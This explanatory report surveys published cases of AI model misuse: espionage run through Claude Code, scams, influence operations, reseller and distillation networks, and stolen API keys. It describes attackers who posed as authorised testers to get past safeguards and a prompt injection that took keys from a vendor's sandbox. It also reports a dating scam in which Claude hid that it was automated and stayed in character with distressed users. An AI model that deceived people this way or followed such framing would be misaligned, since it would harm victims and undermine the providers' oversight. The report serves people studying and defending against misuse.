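OpenAI thinks the network probably defrauded hundreds of people a month. The main evidence is what the scammers typed, which suggests that they held hundreds of conversations at a time and took in thousands of dollars a day. OpenAI couldn't verify these figures. Scammers have reasons to exaggerate to their bosses, but less reason to falsify their own bookkeeping.

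The two other scam cases in OpenAI's reports used only ChatGPT accounts. In one, the scammers posed as lawyers who could recover money people had lost to fraud, and they most often asked ChatGPT for translation. The other, which OpenAI described in July, combined romance, investment and gambling scams with fake police fines, and probably operated around the Cambodian border city of Poipet. Its managers also kept records of workers' debts and fines in ChatGPT, and some conversations referred to escape attempts, so some of the people typing the prompts may have been victims of trafficking. An identity check on such a worker would identify the victim instead of the people running the scam.

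Actors can also run such scams outside chat. In the one scam case from Anthropic, an app studio bought access through resellers and had Claude produce about 2.4 million messages in two weeks.

### Espionage through Claude Code

The table omits the best-known case because Anthropic published it in November 2025, just outside the period it covers. Anthropic concluded with high confidence that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group got into a small number of them.

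The operators built a framework that connected Claude Code to ordinary security-testing software. A person picked the targets. Claude then looked for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data. People stepped in at perhaps four to six decision points in each campaign, and Anthropic estimates that the model did 80–90% of the hands-on work. The operators divided the attack into small technical tasks and told Claude that it worked for a security company carrying out authorised tests. Claude sometimes reported passwords that didn't work or presented public information as secret.

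Anthropic banned the accounts as it found them. The access channel in this case, the most discussed in the field, is publicly known, but Anthropic did not explain how a group in China, where it doesn't offer Claude, had obtained the accounts.

By September 2026, Anthropic was reporting that every class of actor it investigated had adopted this way of working, and that anyone could download attack frameworks that reproduce much of the Chinese group's software. The Russian espionage group in the table, the closest successor, targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly connected with Ukraine and its drone suppliers. Its AI agents checked whether security products detected its malware and, if so, rebuilt the malware until it went undetected. Its human operators spent much of their time adjusting the Claude Code instructions that drove the process.

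### State groups on Gemini

Google's evidence is mostly about state-backed hackers who used the ordinary Gemini app. In January 2025 its threat intelligence team counted more than 20 groups linked to China, more than ten linked to Iran, nine linked to North Korea and three linked to Russia. The Iranian groups used Gemini most. They researched targets, translated text, drafted phishing messages and asked for help with code. Google found that Gemini made them more productive but did not see it give them new abilities. That judgement is nearly two years old and models have improved greatly since, so it is weak evidence of what a state group could do with Gemini today.

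A later Google report, from November 2025, describes another case of a user revealing incriminating details. An Iranian group asked Gemini for help with a script and pasted in the address of the server that controlled its malware, along with an encryption key. Google used this information to disrupt the group's wider operation.

In the Google cases, government-backed professional hackers, who presumably had a choice of tools, used a consumer chat app. This was before coding agents became popular, so some of these groups have probably switched to them since. The channel an actor uses can depend as much on when the misuse happened as on the type of harm.

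### Do different harms use different channels?

On a quick reading, the table supports the common assumption. Of the 22 influence and scam cases, 11 ran on a chat app alone, compared with none of the 12 intrusion or weapons cases. Three of those 12 ran on a coding agent, and another used both a chat app and a coding agent.

Most of this pattern comes from combining cases from two companies that report differently. All 11 of those chat cases come from OpenAI, whose 2026 reports contain no intrusions to compare them with. Anthropic reports nine influence cases but names the product in only two, and neither product is the chat app. The only case in which Anthropic names the chat app alone is that of the Iranian developer, who was writing malware.

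OpenAI's 2025 reports also weaken the division. The October edition of *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes Chinese-language accounts that used ChatGPT for help with phishing. Russian-speaking groups in the same report tried to refine programs for controlling computers remotely and stealing passwords, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI details expanding efforts to disrupt malicious use of AI* (2025). The June edition (2025) had already included hacking, social engineering and influence work among its ten cases.

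In these cases, the type of task explains the choice of access channel better than the type of harm does. People who want text written, translated or polished use a chat app, since copying a few paragraphs by hand is easy. People who want to produce the same text hundreds of times write a script for the API, as the Bangladeshi operator did. People who want to build software are better off with a coding agent, whatever the software is for.

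In several cases, actors misused accounts they had opened themselves. In one influence case, a Turkish company ran about 1,000 fake accounts on X as a commercial service aimed at Malaysian voters, and used Claude Code mainly to build control panels for them. In Yemen, a group developing guided rockets used separate Claude Code sessions to write code, do research and check the code. The group test-fired a rocket, which seems to have failed, and within hours asked Claude why.

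The clearest example is an Anthropic case about Chinese police surveillance, in which people with the same mission used Claude differently. A city's cyber police unit used Claude Code to collect posts, query a government database and send daily reports to supervisors. A police academy student used a single prompt to get Claude to name ten private citizens for "control", with an enforcement category for each. The student's method needed no automation, but it was probably no less harmful to the ten people.

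That example also shows why a more automated channel does not necessarily cause worse harm. Anthropic makes the same point about intrusions, because a human directed every step of several of the most serious ones. Both companies rate influence operations on the Breakout Scale, a rough public measure that runs from one, for a campaign confined to a single community, to six. They rated at least four of the 18 influence cases at four or above. One controlled the output of a radio station in the Central African Republic, two got articles onto established news sites, and one ran a front organisation in Latin America.

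These four all had a way to reach real audiences. In a case reported by OpenAI, a user in Russia generated seven posts from one prompt, and six appeared on X under different accounts. Although the model and channel were the same, the post from an account with over 600,000 followers got more than 150,000 views, while the post from an account with 827 followers got 57.

Intrusions probably do lean towards coding agents, judging mainly by Anthropic's larger study and the amount of automation in the cases. Most scams and propaganda probably still involve somebody typing into a chat app. But a safeguard designed on the assumption that misuse of chat apps is limited to writing text, and misuse of coding agents to hacking, would miss malware written on free accounts and do too little to catch people building software for propagandists.

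### What the case reports leave out

Anthropic publishes its most notable cases, and there is no sign that OpenAI picks its cases at random. Anthropic's 44 cases involve thousands of accounts, mostly from the distillation campaigns, but these are a tiny share of the millions it bans. Case reports can show that a route exists and how people use it, but not how common it is.

Some kinds of harm are also more likely to be noticed. OpenAI began looking into the Poipet scam network after a lead from WhatsApp, and into a Russian propaganda account after a lead from Meta. Anthropic found the Central African operation through a tip from a research group that tracks the Wagner mercenary organisation, and a Kenyan operation through a tip from OpenAI. Influence operations and scams leave posts and messages on other companies' platforms, and investigators can match these to text that a model generated.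 Someone who asks a chatbot how to track a former partner leaves no such trace. None of the 57 cases is of this kind, though such misuse almost certainly occurs.

The table is also limited because case reports record the channel where the provider saw the actor, which may not be where the harmful work took place. The best example is a user connected with Chinese law enforcement, whom OpenAI wrote about in February. In October 2025 this person asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, now Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later the user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had gone ahead without its help.

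The user's other documents described a much larger effort, with 300 operators in one province, thousands of fake accounts and Chinese open-weight models running on local machines. None of the campaign's posts that OpenAI found seemed to come from OpenAI's models. The table counts this as a ChatGPT case, although the user mostly used ChatGPT for paperwork.

The Russian operation in Latin America is similar. Its operators reached ChatGPT through VPNs and used it mainly to write reports to an unknown superior, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). Local employees, who apparently did not know they were working for Russians, wrote much of what the operation's fake research centre published, as Antoniuk (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*. The Iranian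 operation in the same OpenAI report instead invented seven Western journalists and used them for nearly 100 articles, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026). Despite these differences, each operation counts as one ChatGPT influence case.

Actors also combine accounts with self-hosted models. A Chinese weapons researcher used Claude's chat, coding and office tools to plan the suppression of air defences, changed the default scenario to targets in Taiwan, and connected the finished software to a model on an internal network. In Mali, a consultant with a Claude subscription built a surveillance platform that covers about 25 million SIM cards. The platform runs on local models, so banning the consultant stopped further development but left the system working. A tally by channel counts such cases under the provider that noticed them and omits the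 self-hosted models.

Even providers that publish a lot don't explain most of what they do. On 8 November 2026, ChatGPT users complained of mass bans, and 机器之心 collected theories about the cause, including a purge of people who resell access. OpenAI had made no public statement by then. If it did remove many misusers that day, they may not appear in any case report.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the only large providers that regularly report on who misuses their own models. Microsoft has published a few cases, the best known of which concerns stolen access. Meta's long-running reports cover fake accounts on its social networks rather than misuse of its AI models. xAI, Mistral and the big Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu, do not seem to publish anything comparable. Anthropic said in September that, to its knowledge, no company had previously published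 evidence of potential misuse for biological weapons on its own platform.

These companies' silence about misuse does not show that their models are not misused. Anthropic found that two of them, DeepSeek and Moonshot, had been secretly passing some users' requests to Claude, which revealed activity that outsiders would not otherwise have known about. One user, probably connected with the Chinese military, believed the model was Moonshot's Kimi and was analysing footage from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu to judge whether one person was behaving abnormally. Engineers who thought they were using DeepSeek were building a case-management system for a city's police, with a tool that compared people's movements with police records. These people had access to a Chinese model and used it for the same kind of surveillance that makes up much of Anthropic's own report.

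## Resellers and pools of fake accounts

Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so Moonshot needed another way to pass its users' requests to the model. Anthropic found that in one ten-day period, Moonshot used a network of 5,380 fake accounts, most of which appeared to be in Singapore or Japan. Measured by requests, most of the misuse that providers have quantified came through networks like this one, and AI companies copying a rival's model sent nearly all of those requests. Scammers and state-linked hackers also use the networks, as do many people who have no bad purpose but live where the provider doesn't sell.

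### How a resale network works

A business can charge people for access to a model without breaking OpenAI's terms. According to *KeyPooling*, a 2026 study of resellers whose customers share keys, the terms let a customer build a product on the API for its own users, but forbid sharing, renting or reselling accounts, and buying, selling or transferring API keys. OpenAI would therefore allow a paid homework helper that runs on one key, but not a shop that sells the key.

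According to Anthropic, resellers open thousands of accounts under false identities and pay with fake or stolen cards. They also use discounted access and stolen API keys, which make up a growing part of their supply. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic names accounts for education, security research and start-ups as the routes that fraudsters exploit most, and says it has tightened its checks on them.

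The reseller then creates a key for each customer. For each request, the reseller's server checks the customer's balance and picks an account from the pool to send it through. If one account fails, the server can try the next.

Setting up a reseller service takes little money or skill. In *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), Zhang, Jiang and colleagues at the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security in Germany studied 17 such services, which they call shadow APIs. Eleven used free software that anyone can download. Individuals with no verifiable identity operated 15 of the services, and only one had a valid company registration. Four had closed by the time the team finished writing.

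Anthropic calls the largest networks "hydra clusters" because a new account replaces each one it bans. They spread their traffic over Anthropic's own API and the cloud platforms that also sell Claude. The cloud companies differ in what they log and what they share with Anthropic, so an investigator may see a campaign's traffic on Anthropic's API and miss the rest. One network ran more than 20,000 fake accounts at once and mixed requests from AI companies with those of unrelated customers to make the pattern harder to spot.

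This mixing is the main reason a provider sees the reseller and not the person behind it. Suppose a network assigns each request at random to one of 20,000 accounts. If a customer sends 200 requests, on average only one pair will land on the same account. The provider's logs would show about 200 accounts that each received one request from this person, mixed with requests from other customers. Real networks probably keep long coding sessions on one account, so the provider sees somewhat more, but it still can't put together the history it would have for someone who signed up directly.

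Providers can sometimes identify the buyer anyway, mostly when the buyer is large. In the campaigns that Anthropic disclosed in February, accounts linked to DeepSeek shared payment methods and sent synchronized requests, and Anthropic traced request metadata to particular researchers. In Moonshot's case, the metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff. Anthropic identified MiniMax from request metadata and infrastructure, and confirmed the timing against the company's public product plans. Anthropic detected that campaign while it was still running, and MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

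Someone who buys ten requests a day leaves no such trace, so the reseller customers providers can name are a biased sample, mostly organisations that sent huge numbers of similar requests.

### Distillation campaigns

Distillation, or training one model on the answers of another, is often legitimate, and developers routinely use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. Anthropic has accused seven Chinese companies of illicit distillation in two disclosures. All figures in the table are Anthropic's, and most are minimums. An exchange is one request and its answer.

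| Company | Exchanges disclosed in February 2026 | Exchanges disclosed in September 2026 | Period of the September figure | Fake accounts in the September report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | None | 151 million | May to July | More than 3,500 on the busiest day |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million | May to July | 5,380 in one ten-day period |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million | 14 days in July | Not given |
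| Zhipu | None | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 273 in one ten-day period |
| Xiaomi | None | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | More than 1,500 |
| MiniMax | 13 million | Not given | Not given | Not given |
| SenseTime | None | Not given; it bought transcripts | Not given | Not given |

The February campaigns involved about 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 accounts. Stan (2026), in *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named*, adds the September figures up to roughly 190 million exchanges. Alibaba accounts for about 80% of that total.

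Traffic per account varied widely. Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests in its ten-day period, fewer than six a day for each account. Many ordinary subscribers send more. Xiaomi averaged about 13 a day. On Alibaba's busiest day, each account handled about 850 exchanges. A limit on requests per account might have slowed Alibaba but would not have affected Moonshot. Some of these accounts may also have served other customers, in which case their total traffic was higher than these averages.

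It is unclear how much of the growth between the two disclosures is real. DeepSeek's total rose about eightyfold, but Anthropic had since built better detectors and knew what to look for. The Alibaba figures raise a more specific doubt because they differ widely for overlapping periods. In June, Anthropic told American senators that Alibaba had used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges between April and June (Constantin, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*, 24 June 2026). Three months later, the figure given for May to July was 151 million.

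At the campaign's peak rate of nearly 3 million exchanges a day, the extra 122 million would take about six weeks. News of the letter came little more than five weeks before the end of July, but the letter's count presumably stopped some time before that news. A late surge therefore isn't impossible, but Alibaba would have had to run near its peak for most of the remaining period. Anthropic probably also linked older traffic to Alibaba after it wrote the letter. Anthropic found that some accounts in one of Alibaba's two pools also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, which shows how difficult it can be to attribute traffic.

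The companies collected Claude's answers in several ways. Alibaba sent Claude tasks, had it write out its reasoning along with each answer, and used the results to train its Qwen models. Xiaomi saved customers' sessions with its MiMo models and replayed them to Claude. DeepSeek selected some of the people using its models through coding agents and sent their requests to Claude instead.

SenseTime bought transcripts from data vendors instead of using fake accounts. The vendors had got them from services that passed users' requests to Claude. MiniMax set up its own reseller through a shell company. The reseller sells access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models but to no Chinese ones, including MiniMax's, and Anthropic concludes that MiniMax built it to collect users' conversations. The concealed ownership is stronger evidence for this than the product list, which is weak evidence alone because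 any reseller in China might specialise in models that people there can't buy directly.

Distillation therefore dominates any count of misuse by volume. Its direct victim is a company whose work a competitor has copied, as when Alibaba trained a model on Claude's answers, rather than a person whose savings or medical records are stolen.

Anthropic argues that distillation also endangers the public, because the copied model keeps the abilities but not the safeguards. It says that in its own research, a distilled model gained dangerous skills in biology and hacking even when the harvested exchanges contained little on those subjects. If that is right, the harm could be very large, but it would come later, through somebody else's use of the copied model. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in this argument and uses it to support American limits on chip exports to China.

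Distillation harms some individuals directly by exposing their data. The sessions Xiaomi replayed contained names, contact details and company information from hundreds of people who wrote in at least a dozen languages. An engineer who thought he was using Moonshot's Kimi gave Claude internal code and working credentials from several large Chinese companies. DeepSeek relayed requests that exposed the credentials for a Russian government database. The requests came from an IT worker handling data for an agency linked to the defence ministry.

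### What the accused companies and outsiders say

The companies have said almost nothing. Moonshot declined to comment to Bloomberg, and DeepSeek didn't answer a request sent outside office hours, according to a report from Taiwan, *Kimi被指找Claude代答，中國AI自主能力受質疑* (林, 2026). Alibaba had not replied to the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, when the paper covered the June accusation in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). The article instead quotes Tian Feng, who calls distillation a widely used technique and the accusation an attempt to hold China back. Tian used to head a research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic added to its list three months later.

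The Chinese government has been more outspoken. On 8 September, two days before Anthropic's second disclosure, American law enforcement and intelligence agencies accused six Chinese companies of extracting answers on a large scale from the models of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, according to *媒体：中国调查深度求索与月之暗面数据安全问题* (俄罗斯卫星通讯社, 2026), a report from the Chinese service of a Russian state news agency. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called the accusation groundless the next day, said that developers everywhere, including American ones, distil models, and threatened countermeasures.

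Distillation is common, as the ministry says. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat research, told Bloomberg that Anthropic uses it to improve its own models. But the ministry's point doesn't address the more specific accusations about false identities, stolen cards and customers whose requests went to a foreign company without their knowledge.

Outsiders have been able to check very little. In July, before Anthropic published its larger September figures, researchers pointed out that American officials had offered no evidence that Moonshot distilled its Kimi K3 model (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). Anthropic has published totals, methods and examples for the September figures, but not the logs that contain the evidence.

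The closest thing to an outside check is the response of China's internet regulator. It summoned all seven companies after the September report and is investigating DeepSeek and Moonshot over user data that may have reached Anthropic, according to The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic*. Regulators have questioned staff at both companies but hadn't decided on any penalty when Stan wrote about the case in late September. An investigation doesn't confirm the claim about rerouted data, but the regulator took the claim seriously enough to act on it, even though the Chinese government had reason to dismiss Anthropic's report as propaganda. The investigation doesn't focus on Alibaba, so it doesn't support the Alibaba figure, which makes up most of the total.

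### A dating scam and a virus laboratory

Two of Anthropic's cases show why resellers matter for harm to other people, even though the amount of traffic was small.

The first, GTG-15001, is an app studio in China that ran more than 20 dating apps aimed at Americans. The apps advertised real people, but Claude wrote for three-quarters of the profiles. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic counted more than 4,700 invented personas in conversation with at least 25,000 people. The conversations totaled 2.36 million messages, or nearly 100 per person. Alibaba sent more messages than this two-week total on its busiest day.

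Users had a message quota and could send more by spending coins they bought in the app, so the studio earned more the longer a conversation lasted. It told Claude never to admit to being automated and to deflect requests for photos and video calls. It also hired people to do what Claude couldn't, such as making live video calls and following users back on social media. A smaller model from another company suggested three replies for each of these workers' chats, and the worker tapped one. The studio's software faked likes and profile visits, and recorded which users had begun to suspect they were talking to a bot.

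The studio used Chinese resellers to get accounts in bulk and to get round Anthropic's ban on use from China. Anthropic could read every message, but this didn't help much, because the instructions to Claude looked like those of an ordinary role-play or companion app, and neither the payments nor the promise of real people appeared in any single exchange. In a few of the conversations that Anthropic sampled, including some where the user had disclosed a serious illness or acute distress, Claude identified the harm in its reasoning but stayed in character.

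Resale also distorts the totals of banned accounts. Most of the studio's accounts belonged to reseller networks, and Anthropic says it often removes such accounts through its general enforcement against account abuse. Anthropic may therefore count an account used for a romance scam as another fake reseller account and never classify it as a scam. Scams run through resellers are probably more common than the one case in Anthropic's report suggests.

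In the second case, a single account relayed tens of thousands of messages between Claude and more than a dozen unrelated customers within days. The account was new and used a randomly generated email address. Its operators logged in through the same servers as a group of fake accounts that Anthropic had already banned.

One of the customers used it to write a grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox and mpox, at a state-associated laboratory. The research would use live viruses in a high-containment facility. Claude drafted the whole application in about an hour, including the central hypothesis, experimental design, dosing and statistics. The research aimed to find genes that the viruses use to shut down one of the body's defences, and to confirm that deleting such a gene weakens the virus in mice. That knowledge could help someone make a safer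 virus for a vaccine, but it could also help someone preserve or strengthen a virus's ability to shut down that defence.

Anthropic's filters did not block the requests, because the project was about weakening a virus. Anthropic does not claim that the scientist meant any harm, and there is no evidence of it. The case was troubling because the risk depended on who was asking, and Anthropic could not tell that from the account. A biologist at a known institute with a normal account could have asked the same questions without much cause for concern. Anthropic also found another platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to American models and was running again within days of a ban.

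Both cases come from Anthropic, the provider with the strongest interest in showing that resellers are dangerous. But they are specific, and in the second Anthropic volunteered that the research had a legitimate purpose and that its own filters had let it through. The cases are good evidence that a single reseller can serve very different people at the same time, but not good evidence of how often those people do harm.

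### State-linked groups that run their own pools

Google, independently of Anthropic, has found account pools used by hackers rather than AI companies. Google Threat Intelligence Group's May 2026 report describes two groups linked to China, which it labels UNC6201 and UNC5673. UNC6201 tried to use a publicly available program that automates sign-up for premium AI accounts. UNC5673, which has attacked governments, mainly in South and South-East Asia, used freely available software to combine several Gemini, Claude and OpenAI accounts into one pool, so that its members could share the cost and use whichever account was working.

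These groups ran, or at least tried to run, the same software as resellers, but for their own use. Resellers and individual misusers can therefore be hard to tell apart. To a provider, a hacking team with 30 pooled accounts may look much like a small reseller with 30 accounts and 100 customers.

In January 2025, Google described state-backed groups using the ordinary Gemini app, so the move to pools within 16 months looks like a trend. Google gives limited evidence for what it calls a shift to "industrial-scale consumption". It names two groups and several types of software, but gives no number of accounts or requests and no example of an attack that depended on the pool. The evidence does show that pooling has spread beyond companies that want training data, and that hackers use several providers at once, so no single provider has a record of everything they did.

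### The ordinary customers

Resellers would have a market even if nobody wanted to misuse a model. OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their services in China, Russia or Iran, and people there can't easily pay an American company. Other buyers want a lower price.

The best evidence about such customers comes from academic research. Zhang and colleagues began with papers from two large AI conferences in 2024 and found 92 projects with public code that used a language model through an API. Of these, 21 used at least one shadow API. The team then traced the addresses in that code to other projects and found 187 papers that relied on the 17 services, 116 of which had passed peer review. Most of the authors worked in places where providers restrict access, especially China. These customers were computer science researchers who left the reseller's address in their published code, which a criminal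 would be unlikely to do.

The same study found that buyers often don't get what they pay for. It tested 24 combinations of service and model from three of the resellers by sending questions whose answers tend to reveal which model is replying. Eleven failed, and three more differed substantially from the official version. On a set of medical exam questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% through Google and about 37% through the resellers. The tests are probabilistic, and some of the differences may come from unreliable service instead of deliberate substitution. But Anthropic found one supposed seller of Claude that was deliberately substituting other models and stealing its customers' credentials.

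Misuse through resellers is harder to estimate because a reseller may substitute a cheaper model for the one it advertises. If a scammer buys "GPT-5" but gets a cheaper model, OpenAI never receives the requests, and the scam is missing from its figures. Buyers have evidently noticed the problem, since *What the Middleman Delivers*, a November 2026 audit of resellers' answers and billing, cites two public websites that test and rank resellers.

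Price, as well as geography, leads people to use unofficial channels. In *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied a related practice, in which programmers turn the free version of an AI service into an API that other software can use. They found 513 public projects that do this. About half use at least one of four free chat services, two of which, DeepSeek and Qwen, are Chinese. People who use a Chinese chatbot this way presumably do so to save money rather than to get around a ban on their country. Of the 62 services whose terms the team could read, 58 prohibit at least one of the practices involved.

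Hou and colleagues also found that 93% of the projects date from 2026. This suggests very fast growth but probably overstates it. Such projects break when a service changes its website, and their owners delete them, so older ones are less likely to turn up in a search.

Nobody has published the share of resellers' customers who are simply people in unserved countries. The evidence suggests that they are the majority, perhaps a large one, counting customers rather than requests. The academic users fit this picture. So does Anthropic's search of 30 days of activity linked to state institutions in adversarial countries, which found about 35 separate research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. That search covered more than resellers, and it looked only at institutions that Anthropic already distrusted, so it probably overstates how common misuse is.

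Counting requests instead of customers could reverse the answer. If a network served 10,000 programmers who each sent 50 requests a day, and one AI company that sent 3 million, the programmers would be nearly all of the customers but would send only one in seven requests. Their requests would also help the company by making its own less conspicuous.

Even a reseller's ordinary customers break the provider's rules, and the provider will ban the accounts they use when it finds them. Anthropic's totals of banned accounts must therefore include some that served mainly harmless people, and quite possibly a great many. Resellers know the most about who their customers are and what they do, since they hold the payment records and can read the requests. A customer database from one large network, seized by police or leaked, would probably show how many customers are harmless better than anything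 a provider could publish.

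## Stolen keys and company accounts

Some accounts in a reseller's pool belong to real customers who don't know that anyone else is using them. A thief with a company's API key needs no false identity, foreign phone number or payment card. Security writers call this LLMjacking, which Hackread's *Microsoft Disrupts Storm-2139 for LLMjacking and Azure AI Exploitation* defines as hijacking large language models by stealing API keys.

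Four of the six hacking cases in Anthropic's September 2026 report involve stolen keys or logins. Anthropic chose the cases, so they don't show how common theft is, but the four include some of the most damaging intrusions that any AI company has described. There are far more leaked keys than known cases of misuse, and that gap is hard to interpret.

### Why a key is worth stealing

A thief can sell a stolen key, often to a broker who supplies unauthorised resellers, and the resellers use it until its allowance runs out. The thief can also use the key to run attacks at the owner's expense. In either case, the provider's records show the owner's name. Anthropic calls these three benefits loot, compute and cover.

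Stolen keys hide an intruder's traffic better when their owners are heavy users. Suppose an intruder's agents send 6,000 requests in a day through one key whose owner normally sends 50. Anyone who checks the usage figures will notice. If the intruder instead spreads the requests over 40 keys whose owners each send 10,000 a day, each owner's traffic rises by 150 requests, or 1.5%, which is probably less than the difference between a busy day and a quiet one. The provider can still detect the misuse by reading the requests, but they will lead it to the victims' accounts rather than the intruder's.

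Someone who steals a key also gets the benefit of any special terms its owner has with the provider. According to Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025), a court filing, Microsoft lets some approved customers control their own content filters, and anyone who stole such a customer's key would presumably get the same treatment. Some thieves consider what access a particular victim has. Anthropic found groups trying to reach restricted models through AI vendors, evaluators and trusted access programmes, which give verified users capabilities that other users don't get.

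### Where keys leak

Microsoft's keys are strings of 52 random characters, too long to guess. Most stolen keys come from customers who published them by accident, according to Anthropic. Programmers leave them in public code, mobile app files, containers (packages that hold a program and everything it needs to run), websites and chatbots, and criminals constantly search these places. Criminals can also steal properly stored keys in an ordinary break-in.

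The best-known count of leaked keys comes from GitGuardian, a company that sells tools for finding them. *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) found 28.65 million new passwords, keys and other secrets in 2025 in public code on GitHub, the largest code-sharing site. Of these, 1,275,105 were for AI services, 81% more than in 2024.

That number should be discounted heavily as a measure of model misuse. "AI services" includes search tools, voice tools and software for building agents as well as models, and leaks of keys for these other services are growing about five times as fast as leaks for the main model providers. The largest number that GitGuardian gives for a single model developer is 113,000 keys for DeepSeek, whose model anyone can download without a key. GitGuardian also added 105 new detectors during the year, many of them for AI services, so some of the 81% increase may come from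 better detection. Its growth rates for single services are also unreliable. Its report gives a 1,255% increase in leaked keys for one search service, while its own blog post about the report gives 135%.

Many leaked keys no longer work, though it is unclear how many. In January 2026, GitGuardian retested credentials it had confirmed as working in 2022, and more than 64% still worked. Few of those can have been AI keys, given the date. GitGuardian also examined secrets that a piece of malware had collected from 6,943 machines, most of them servers that build software automatically. Of the 33,185 different secrets, at least 3,760 (11%) still worked. The two percentages are compatible because the first test began with secrets that worked, while the second included everything the malware collected. If one in ten of the AI secrets leaked in 2025 worked, thieves would have had more than 100,000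 to choose from.

Outsiders can search only public code, but GitGuardian found that companies' private code collections are six times as likely to contain secrets as public ones. It also found that 28% of the leaks it tracks inside companies start outside code, in places such as chat or ticketing systems. An intruder who gets into a company can therefore expect to find keys there.

### A month on other people's keys

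GTG-50029 is the clearest case of misuse that depended on theft. In the spring of 2026 one French-speaking hacktivist (a hacker with a political cause) attacked European political parties, media organisations, think tanks and the software companies that serve them. Anthropic says the campaign ran for a month entirely on stolen API keys.

The hacktivist wrote a program that searched public containers for exposed keys and checked which ones worked. The software then rotated among the working keys, so that the attack traffic mixed with the owners' traffic. Claude helped write and debug an attack on a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, the software behind many websites, and the attack worked on at least four sites. Groups of AI agents scouted targets, reviewed code and checked one another's findings.

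Anthropic tracked 42 targets, and the hacktivist broke into at least 14. They took about 140,000 records, including users' political opinions, from a platform that manages political campaigns. In total, they stole between 12 and 26 gigabytes of databases, with details of party donors and members, a mailbox of 15,000 messages, and student applications, some from children. The hacktivist combined this with tens of millions of rows from other people's leaks, including national health identifiers, and built a dark web search engine where anyone could search by name for people linked to the targeted movement.

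One person did all of this without an account and without paying for the AI. A usage limit on the key would have helped only if it were low enough to hinder the key's legitimate owner.

### A victim's key used on the next victims

GTG-50014 is Anthropic's label for several suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals companies' data and threatens to publish it. One of them, a French speaker, ran ten rented servers that downloaded 1.8 million different Android apps and searched them for credentials. A second system collected stolen GitHub access tokens. The two systems provided the initial access in most of that person's confirmed breaches.

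In several intrusions, the affiliates obtained a target's AI keys from its software suppliers as a by-product of the attack. A company could therefore lose a key even if its own systems were secure. According to Anthropic, the attackers used one such key for roughly three weeks to break into a French retail chain, probe an online identity platform, continue attacking a nonprofit they had already breached, and work on a shop for stolen payment cards that posed as a French police site.

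In the group's worst breaches, the affiliates took more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider, including millions of payment card records, and reached systems holding tens of millions of passenger records at an airline. Anthropic ties the stolen key only to the smaller attacks in the previous paragraph. It also banned accounts associated with the affiliates, so they evidently had ordinary access to Claude as well. A count of how actors obtained access would have to list this group under both "own account" and "theft", and nobody outside Anthropic could say how much of its use fell under each.

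Nobody stopped the misuse for three weeks, and several parties could each have missed it for a different reason. The supplier that lost the key may not have known it held a valuable one. The key's owner would have had to notice extra usage on its bill. The provider saw a paying customer start to include attacks in its requests, as security companies do every day.

### Thirty AI companies in four days

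GTG-50020 is a Russian-speaking criminal who used to break into hotel booking and financial technology companies. In one intrusion, the actor took about 26 gigabytes of data and sought $1.5 million to $2.5 million for it. The actor then turned to the AI industry.

The actor used prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in text that an AI system will read, so that the system follows them as if its owner had written them. The target was an AI vendor that automatically tested software in a sandbox, a sealed-off environment. The sandbox contained working keys for several AI providers, and the actor obtained them. According to Anthropic, the actor's software then switched from its own keys to the vendor's and continued attacking the vendor and other targets. Over about four days, the actor tried similar techniques on roughly thirty AI companies. Anthropic doesn't say how many of them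 lost keys.

The actor's stated goal was to access an unreleased version of Claude, but more than a dozen attempts failed. The actor also ran a system that bypassed identity checks on financial and shopping sites.

Anthropic stresses that in this case, as in the others, the thieves took keys from customers and never got into its own systems. It has an obvious interest in saying so, but the cases support the claim, since each theft involved a named kind of weakness on the customer's side. However strict the provider makes its own checks, it still depends on how thirty smaller companies store their keys.

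### The fake reseller

GTG-50021, a Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group, claimed to sell access to Claude but swapped in another model. Customers had to install software that collected their real Anthropic logins, which the group sold to other resellers.

Anthropic describes another operation that worked in much the same way, using fake copies of popular AI tools, including Claude Code. If a victim changed a compromised login, the software on their machine sent the new one to the thief too. Resetting a key, the standard advice after a leak, therefore doesn't help until the victim finds the software.

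People who lose access this way are probably slow to report it, because they would have to admit they were trying to buy something the provider forbids. The provider may therefore first notice strange activity on a victim's account, and may well ban it along with the reseller's fake accounts.

### The Storm-2139 lawsuit

One company's account is the only source for all four of those cases. Microsoft's lawsuit over a group it calls Storm-2139 is useful because it comes from a different provider and its claims appear in a court filing that names defendants.

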